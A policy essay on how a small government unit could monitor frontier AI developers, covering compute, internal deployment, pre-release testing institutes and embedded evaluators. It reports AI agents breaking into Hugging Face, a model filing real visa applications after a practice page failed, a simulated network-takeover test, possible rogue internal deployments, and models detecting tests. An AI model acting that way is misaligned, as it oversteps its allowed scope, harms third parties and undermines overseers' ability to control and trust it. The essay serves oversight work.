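# Tracking frontier AI developers: what a small national monitoring unit could observe and how it could forecast advances

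## What a monitoring unit is for and where the idea came from

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. They know weeks or months before anyone else what their newest models can do, how much computing power went into them and what they plan to train next. Governments have to prepare for the possible consequences, such as models breaking into hospital networks or taking over jobs, but most get this information only when the public does. A monitoring unit is a small standing team, in a ministry or a think tank, that tries to shorten this delay. It follows the leading AI companies and reports to its government on what their models can do and what is coming.

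Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. What outsiders know about how much more capable these companies' private models are than their public ones is mostly hearsay. In November 2026, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeated claims, first published by the news site Axios, that some unreleased models are far more capable than anything the public can use. The claims are second-hand and may be exaggerated, and most governments have no way to check them.

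### From the data centre to the public

A developer first buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips and installs them in a data centre, which needs land, permits and as much electricity as a sizeable town. Outsiders can spot a building of that size in planning files and satellite images months before it runs a model, though they cannot tell from the building which model it is for.

Developers train a model by running a program on many chips for weeks or months. The program uses data to adjust the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its answers. The standard measure of training is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to pay for it. Outsiders can see almost nothing during training, but after the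 model is released they can estimate the compute from whatever the developer chooses to publish.

Once the model works, the developer's staff start using it for their own work, before or without releasing it. This is called internal deployment. Part of that work is building the next model, so people who worry about sudden progress watch AI R&D automation, which is the share or kind of AI research and engineering that AI systems do. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, according to Business Standard. Internal deployment is the hardest stage to observe from outside because it needs no permit and produces nothing for sale. Outsiders depend on the company's own statements or on leaks, which may come months late or not at all.

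Testing overlaps with internal use. The developer runs its own tests and sometimes allows pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines the model before release. The testers learn the results at once, but everyone else has to wait until the release or later.

Most outsiders can't examine a model properly until its developer releases it. If the developer sells access over the internet, anyone who pays can query the model that same day, but they can't see its parameters. If the developer publishes the parameters, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can run and test it without the developer's consent. Most developers also publish a system card, a long document that describes their tests and the risks they found.

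Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find and exploit flaws in software, is an example of how these delays add up. Anthropic first used an early version internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, according to its system card. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested an early version in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in an account of its own tests. METR added its result to its public chart on 8 May, according to the log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That was 73 days after the first internal use and 31 days after the announcement.

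The result was a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. This estimate came late and was also imprecise. Its uncertainty range was 8.5 to 55 hours, since only five of METR's 228 tasks were long enough to test a model at that level.

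This delay can arise without anyone hiding anything, because a measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks and its policy is to publish once a model is public and it can stand behind the estimate. METR warns that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing can be significant, and that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. At the May update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models it had not yet measured. A government that relies on the chart will therefore get results late and miss some models.

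### Five questions, three routes

A monitoring unit has to answer five questions.

1. What can the released models do? The unit can read published results and run tests of its own, often with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that gives different models comparable scores.
2. What exists unreleased? This covers models in training, models in internal use, and models that a developer has finished and decided to hold back.
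3. What inputs are the developers adding? Chips, electricity, data, money and staff all count. Some of these serve as leading indicators, measurements that tend to move before the capability of interest does.
4. How fast will things move? Here the unit has to forecast, and above all to warn of a capability jump, an advance that is larger or earlier than the trend so far would have led one to expect.
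5. What has already touched the country? A model may have helped someone attack a national network, or a developer's agents may have reached a public system by accident, long before the government hears of it.

Mythos Preview is a fair candidate for a capability jump. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The post puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 points and Mythos Preview at about 161, both read by eye from a chart. A gain of that size had previously taken some six months. The pace more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, if the new trend line starts at Opus 4.6, but it does not quite double if the line starts at Opus 4.5. So few data points are weak evidence of a lasting speed-up, but they are decent evidence of a surprise.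 The post's author had speculated about the pace of progress in the previous article and admits to having missed the jump completely.

Because forecasts fail like this, a unit should score its own forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04 on that question, and one who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.49.

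Information can reach the unit by three routes. One is public sources, which include system cards, benchmark results, company accounts, satellite images and the unit's own tests of models it can buy or download. These sources work well for tracking released models and the inputs to AI development, but poorly for anything a developer keeps private.

Developers can agree to give outsiders access to information they do not publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished facts, such as how they used those models themselves. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. METR could not have reached this conclusion from system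 cards alone. However, the developer decides what to show under such an agreement, and the findings still take time. The exercise covered February and March, and METR's list of research dates the report to 19 May. A closer form of this arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff.

The third route is law, which can compel developers to report. Even in the United States, where most of them are based, people still disagree about what such a law should require. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation under which firms would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks mandatory reporting of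 incidents to Congress might win support from a large majority in both parties. He also considers it entirely possible that China's government is stealing the parameters of American models, and so has fuller access to them than the American government does. This is a podcast host's conjecture, but if it is right, hosting the developers doesn't guarantee that a government knows the most about them.

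A unit can do all this with a short list of companies. The four in METR's exercise belong on it, and so does Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok models METR has also measured. Three Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also appear in METR's log from March 2025 to May 2026. They matter for another reason too, because they publish the parameters of many of their models, and anyone in the country can download those models and strip out the safeguards. A small team can follow these eight companies by hand. The list can stay this short because few can afford to train models at the frontier, and because what the leading models can do this year is a good guide to what cheaper models will do later. It would have to grow if much cheaper training methods appeared.

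### The proposal of 2021

The case for making this a routine task of government dates from Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Whittlestone and Clark observed that AI repeatedly caught governments off guard. Officials convened experts after something had already happened, which was slow, and no government systematically collected the data the field was producing. They wanted governments to have regular measures of AI, much as they have inflation figures for the economy.

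They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is doing this routinely so that changes show. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested several companies' systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the American standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Both were one-time audits. A government that ran such tests continuously would notice when a system got worse, or when a new one had the same fault. It could also compare trends. They chose a good example of this five years before Mythos Preview: if offensive uses of AI in computer security were advancing faster than defensive ones, a government could put money into defence.

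Whittlestone and Clark named two broad areas for governments to track: the capabilities and effects of systems already in use, and the development of new capabilities. For new capabilities, they suggested counting research papers by topic, following scores on established benchmarks, and watching inputs such as data, funding and compute. Compute came closest to an early warning. They noted that research on language models had linked the computing power used in development to the potential for later benefit and harm, so a government that knew where large amounts of it were going could guess early who was about to build a powerful system.

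Government would set the aims and keep the core data and tools, while universities, companies and research institutes could do much of the rest under contract. Keeping the core in-house would help the results fit the decisions officials faced and give the state people who understood the technology. Whittlestone and Clark most feared that a measurement body would produce figures nobody in policy had asked for, so they advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a clear need and to named users in government. Their proposed pilots ranged from a record of harms caused by AI to a count of who controls the talent, data and computing power.

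In a footnote, they specified that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek more corporate information than a standard customer could expect to get. The one exception was security, where some monitoring would rely on classified data or on confidential exchanges between industry and government about emerging threats.

Clark worked at Anthropic, then a new company, and the acknowledgements thank Dario Amodei, who runs it. A rule that governments should see only what customers see is convenient for a company with models to protect, which is a reason to read the proposal with some caution. But the paper's main argument was that companies knew too much more than governments, which Clark would have been unlikely to press if he only wanted governments to leave companies alone. A government could also start monitoring within this limit immediately, without a new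 law or any company's permission. The limit excluded less information in 2021, because developers still published a good deal about how they built their models, but it did exclude unreleased models. Of the five questions, the paper therefore helps most with those about released systems, inputs and effects within the country, somewhat with the pace of progress, and very little with what a developer is keeping to itself.

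### What came of the predictions

Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not adopt the proposal. Governments adopted parts of it, Britain more than most, so what happened next is not a clean test of those predictions.

They expected companies to exploit the lack of monitoring by deploying AI that harmed third parties, while governments lacked the tools to respond. They were right about the tools in the United States. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the American testing centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and the industry has largely been left to police itself. There has also been harm. Business Standard lists AI agents that got past security controls, reached real-world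 systems and went beyond their assigned tasks. The claim that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring is harder to support, since nothing in these accounts suggests that a developer went ahead with something because it knew that no one was measuring.

Whittlestone and Clark's prediction about surprise has held up best. They expected the information gap to widen, deployments to catch policymakers unprepared, and hurried, imprecise and uninformed lawmaking to follow. The gap did widen, as developers stopped publishing details of their training. The commentary *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* argues that Mythos Preview took the United States by surprise in large part because the country's testing centre was so badly underfunded, with a budget it puts at $15 million. Germany then moved to found its own institute and asked for access to the model. Britain was better placed because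 AISI had tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, and could describe Mythos Preview as a step up in a trend that was already rising steeply. One model and a few countries are weak evidence, but the contrast is what Whittlestone and Clark would have expected.

The lawmaking went differently. Washington produced a framework for reviewing frontier models and did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read it while open-source developers were largely left out. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That is imprecise enough to count for the prediction, though a secret executive framework is a stranger outcome than the rushed statute that was predicted.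 For a country without a frontier developer, whether developers can share models with foreign governments may matter more than anything else in the framework.

Their last prediction was that others would fill the gap, most likely bodies paid for by the private sector and serving narrow commercial interests. Others did fill it, but the commercial part of the prediction looks mostly wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) surveyed who was already monitoring AI and found two trackers run by venture capitalists, along with a Stanford index, the non-profit Epoch, a volunteer database of incidents, the forecasting site Metaculus and a project of the European Commission. Some monitoring does depend on AI companies, but for access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, and much of its work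 would stop without access.

The Institute's survey also shows the gaps in existing monitoring. Annual reports go out of date within months. Epoch's database of large models depended on what developers published, so it missed unreleased models and could only describe past developments. The incident database over-represented spectacular failures that made the news, and an earlier review had found that Metaculus forecasters tended to expect AI advances sooner than they came. None of these bodies could compel companies to disclose information.

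### Beyond the customer's view

By 2023 an ordinary customer could see less than in 2021. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it declined to share the model's training compute or design, citing competition and safety. Three months later Mulani and Whittlestone openly departed from the old limit in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Whittlestone had also co-written the 2021 paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the new proposal in the week that three developers promised the British government early access to their models.

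Mulani and Whittlestone thought early access was not enough. They asked developers to voluntarily send the government a "training run report" for a small number of especially large or general models. Half of the report would cover capability: the model's purpose and every test the developer had run on it, with the results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as attacking computer systems or designing weapons. The other half would cover compute: the number of operations, the training time, and the number, type, location and ownership of the chips. The developer would file a first version before training began and fuller versions during training, before release and after release. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted at least a month's notice before training and another month's before release.

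They thought access to a finished model could not replace such a report. The developer may have run tests that the government lacks the skill to run, some facts cannot be learned by using a model, however long one tries, and the report arrives while the model is still unfinished. They proposed a team of one policy manager and two subject experts, perhaps on loan from elsewhere, to read the reports.

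Mulani and Whittlestone saw two dangers. Reports could leak to competitors or criminals, so only a few trusted officials should see the full text. Developers that must hand over bad test results may also decide to run fewer tests. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, possibly including protection from liability. They kept the scheme voluntary, with one recipient in government, partly so that developers would not have to answer the same request several times. The scheme therefore depends on goodwill, and developers with something worrying to report have the most reason to drop out.

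The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, published its report a month later. It adopted Whittlestone and Clark's distinction between measurement and monitoring and their advice to start small, and it endorsed GovAI's plan as one way to run a pilot. It said government should ask developers to report planned large training runs, and should also build its own picture of compute from financial reports, import duties, export controls and information companies volunteered. The Institute differed from GovAI on compulsion, suggesting that where companies would not share information voluntarily, a statutory duty to disclose could apply to systems above a set level of risk, and providers of rented computing power could have to demand paperwork from customers who train models. It also cautioned that more efficient training, or a shift to specialised models, could make compute a poorer guide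 to capability.

Mythos Preview shows the value of seeing more than a customer can. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so a unit that kept to the customer's view, the limit of 2021, would have had nothing to test in February, in March or after the announcement in April. Under GovAI's scheme, the unit would have known of the model before its training began if Anthropic had taken part.

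Both proposals were written for Britain, which is home to Google DeepMind and had three developers ready to make promises. The Institute pointed out that much frontier development happens abroad and that a government's special powers to gather information often don't apply outside its borders. A smaller country with no developer of its own starts with only what a customer can see. It has to get anything further by agreement, from the companies or from a government that already has it.

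## The British and American testing institutes: access by agreement

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models before public release. Neither can order developers to hand anything over, so both see only what the companies agree to show them. The British body has money, staff and easy access to the prime minister, while the American one lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its results. A small country would be asking for the same kind of access with less to offer in return.

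### Britain builds a team

AISI began in June 2023 as a taskforce inside the British science ministry. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), the ministry then had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, by its own count, the team had more than 50 years of combined frontier experience. Adding up years makes any team look more experienced, but the choice of measure shows that the taskforce thought it was short of frontier expertise.

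It hired from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and let its research director keep his post at Oxford. Partners including the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, which later became METR, helped with work it could not yet do alone. Its director came from the prime minister's private office, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary, so a worrying result could reach the top of government without first going through a ministry. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board.

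The prime minister announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would give the taskforce deep access to their models before most of its team was in place. The companies were dealing with the leader of a large economy who was about to host the first international summit on AI safety. A smaller country can copy the taskforce's hiring and reporting line, but it probably cannot secure the same promise of access.

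The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. It now has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That puts its funding at somewhat under $90 million a year. It has advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical staff, which is good pay for the civil service but poor compared with what developers offer.

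AISI has no regulatory powers, so its influence depends on who listens to it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. Transformer reports that AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on defending networks, and shares its findings with regulators. This arrangement would be cheap to copy, and one person with posts in both the unit and another part of government may do more for the unit's influence than a larger budget would.

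### What a tester receives

OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. AISI must have had access to these models early enough for the companies to include its findings. How early AISI gets access depends on the developer, since no British rule sets a minimum.

METR has published a fuller list of what an outside tester gets. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the finished model and a version without safeguards, which it calls "railfree". Removing safeguards lets testers measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to attack a test network, the tester doesn't learn whether it could, and a determined user will try to get around the refusal.

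METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, where a tester can look for signs that the model is cheating or suspects it is being tested. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models as agents. A model looks weaker than it is when such software is badly configured. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier exercise with several developers.

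In return, METR had to accept a non-disclosure agreement under which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text METR published. A government tester would want everything on this list, but it would be wise to refuse the approval requirement, at least for what it tells its own ministers, because the developer could otherwise edit its warnings.

### A simulated break-in

In April 2026 AISI published results from a test that shows what this access is good for. It had built a simulated company network and had models try to break in and take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to gaining full control, and a model has to chain them together by itself. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly two working days to do this.

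Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Ten attempts are so few that 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even so, a 30% success rate is more alarming than it may look, because an attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success. A 30% success rate also requires great reliability at each step, since a model that faced 32 equally hard steps would have to succeed at each about 96% of the time to finish three runs out of ten.

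The average number of steps completed is probably more useful to a monitoring unit than the number of completed attacks. No model completed an attack until April, when the count jumped, so anyone watching only that count had no warning. The average number of steps could rise beforehand, so a long task with partial credit can give early warning that a pass-or-fail task can't. AISI runs such tests on successive models, which also lets it estimate how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish is doubling.

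The simulation was easier than a real attack in that no defenders were watching the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. The result is more informative about small and neglected networks, which are common in every country.

Testing agents in this way is itself hazardous. In July 2026 agents under test took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and in the best-known case OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A minor fault can cause such an accident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department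 website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

A company that does this owes an apology, but a government unit would have interfered with another country's ministry or firm in its state's name. Any unit that tests agents should run them on a network with no route to the internet. If a test needs the internet, someone who can stop it should be watching.

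### The American centre

The American institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026, after President Trump decided to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

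The administration describes the centre as a service to industry as much as a check on it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's first role as being companies' main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to secure American dominance of international standards. These last two duties are relevant to any foreign unit that asks CAISSI for help.

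NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says the centre received seventeen tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. It lists six teams, one of which works with developers on tests before release, but says that none of them is hiring.

Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became head of the centre in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer links partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST has been standing in since. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

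It is unclear how complete the halt was. NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre may have published the assessment just before the order, or the order may exempt Chinese models, whose weaknesses an American government has no reason to hide. Either way, outsiders lost a source of information on American models when those models were causing the most concern. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

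ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, cites two anonymous former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, or that the White House will tone them down to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new task force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned.

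The optimists have a point, because the centre had little influence where it was. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But according to Transformer, a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary, decided the outcome, and the tests had little effect. The centre had just as little influence when the government delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it. Many people in Washington think the centre has some of the best technical staff in the city, but nobody was obliged to listen to them.

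### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after reports of agents escaping their makers' control, Trump said he would form the task force that the White House pointed to, an "AI Force" modelled on his Space Force. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said its purpose was to coordinate the work of federal agencies, ExecutiveGov reported. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

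Five days later he named the leaders of what was now the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

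The Force's first case was the visa applications filed by Anthropic's model. The Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government in October, but its model had filed the first application in May.

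On 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day period in which the Force has to work out how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: to computer security and critical infrastructure, from biology and other research with military uses, and from models that escape control. It put Michael in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. A day later NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

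Participants in the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The demand for immediate disclosure therefore relied on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president. That may be a strong motive for a company that has just seen export controls imposed on a rival, or on itself. But it is unpredictable, and it gives a company no reason to tell any other government. Some state and foreign laws, by contrast, do require developers to report.

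On 3 December, members of the Force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the deadlines they agreed for the accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models stay out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. CNA gives no date for Michael's reporting system.

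A foreign unit can check on 1 January which companies have named an auditor, and ask each whether the auditor's findings will be public.

### Why the two institutes diverged

CAISI has much less money than AISI, though published estimates of the difference vary. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer puts CAISI's budget at about one-sixth of AISI's, while the Associated Press, which counts only the appropriation, puts it at one-eighth. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

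Funding explains the difference in the two institutes' output better than the difference in their influence. With three times the staff, AISI can test more models and look harder for flaws. But the American centre had only a marginal role in decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6, even though both are American models made by companies subject to American law. Even if Congress tripled the centre's budget, the president might not listen to it more.

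AISI is no further from politics than CAISI. Its predecessor reported to the prime minister from the start, and AISI's chief technology officer now advises him. Critics object to much the same closeness in Washington. In Britain it has helped technical findings reach senior levels of government, and so far no prime minister has removed an AISI head over a grudge against a company or ordered the institute to stop publishing. A prime minister could do either at any time, because AISI's independence rests on custom, as CAISI's did until April 2026.

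American lawmakers have sought a firmer legal basis for the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its role into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to offer. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license the organisations that audit models. Codifying the role would make the centre harder to abolish, but neither bill would make a president act on its results. A unit elsewhere could protect itself more simply by publishing on a fixed schedule from its first month, so that readers could at least see if a minister later stopped a report.

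### What the companies get out of it

Developers have their own reasons to cooperate with testers. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside tests check its safety claims, guard against blind spots and help to build trust. AISI also finds vulnerabilities, which a company would rather learn about from a government tester than from a criminal. Developers probably also cooperate defensively, so that someone in government understands their models when other officials get frightened.

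A small unit can offer some of these benefits, though not much political protection. It can test a model in its country's language, or against the kinds of systems the country's hospitals and tax office use. A company might value this testing because it would not do the work itself.

The information that companies withhold is mostly what a forecaster would want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that the company will not publish. Developers also choose when testing starts, and they have usually chosen to start late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, thinks this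 misses a good deal, because a model may do its worst damage during internal deployment, months before anyone outside sees it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model does not reveal those. Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports Apollo's case. It arose from a model at a much earlier stage of development, so even a perfect test of the final version would have come too late. Pre-deployment testing gives a government information about a model a few weeks before its release, but little about models still in training.

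### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to close that gap. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

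Anthropic's arrangement with METR started in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content.

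The other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the review. It also plans a middle level, at which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions.

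These terms came out of a dispute. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. If so, the terms can change, and a government negotiating its own agreement shouldn't treat the first draft as final.

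OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets the access its own project needs, not the general access an employee has. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will study the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample intermediate versions of the model. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its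 part looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's publication terms for Apollo are tighter than Anthropic's for METR. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and readers can learn something from those refusals.

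OpenAI's staff may be wary of talking to outside evaluators at all. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If staff believe Balesni, evaluators who depend on frank conversations have a problem even if the company is right.

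### Are the evaluators captured?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take back. The comparison with bank supervision fails for a similar reason, since a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Gyges also thinks METR is too close to the companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the legal standards for accountants, Gyges thinks, METR would probably have to withdraw.

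The field is small. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and sat on the British taskforce's first advisory board. He was head of safety at the American centre from 2024 to 2026. He still advises it and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, according to Wiblin's introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. These roles don't show that his judgement can be bought, and in those lectures he argues that developers should probably slow down now, which is hardly the company's position. But a regulator in another industry would struggle to defend so many overlapping roles.

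The best reply to concerns about evaluators' independence is that most people who can test a frontier model have worked with or near the companies that build them, so a rule excluding them all would leave testers who could not do the job. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially, which addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest but not friendships. METR's report on the "rogue deployments" that agents could plausibly start inside four companies is also some evidence of its independence, because an evaluator captured by the companies would be unlikely to publish it.

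The reply holds if evaluators are meant to supply facts, but not if they are meant to control developers. METR can find that Anthropic broke a promise and publish that finding, subject to redactions, but it cannot make Anthropic stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

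The first half of that verdict matters more to a monitoring unit, which does not need to control anyone. The unit can treat a critical finding by an embedded evaluator as strong evidence, since both the friendships and the contract encourage favourable findings. A clean report deserves less weight, and the unit should read the list of redactions before the conclusions. State testers face less of this pressure because the developer does not pay their salaries and cannot dismiss them. They still lose their access if the company withdraws its consent, and their own government can silence them, as the American centre found.

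### Models that anyone can test

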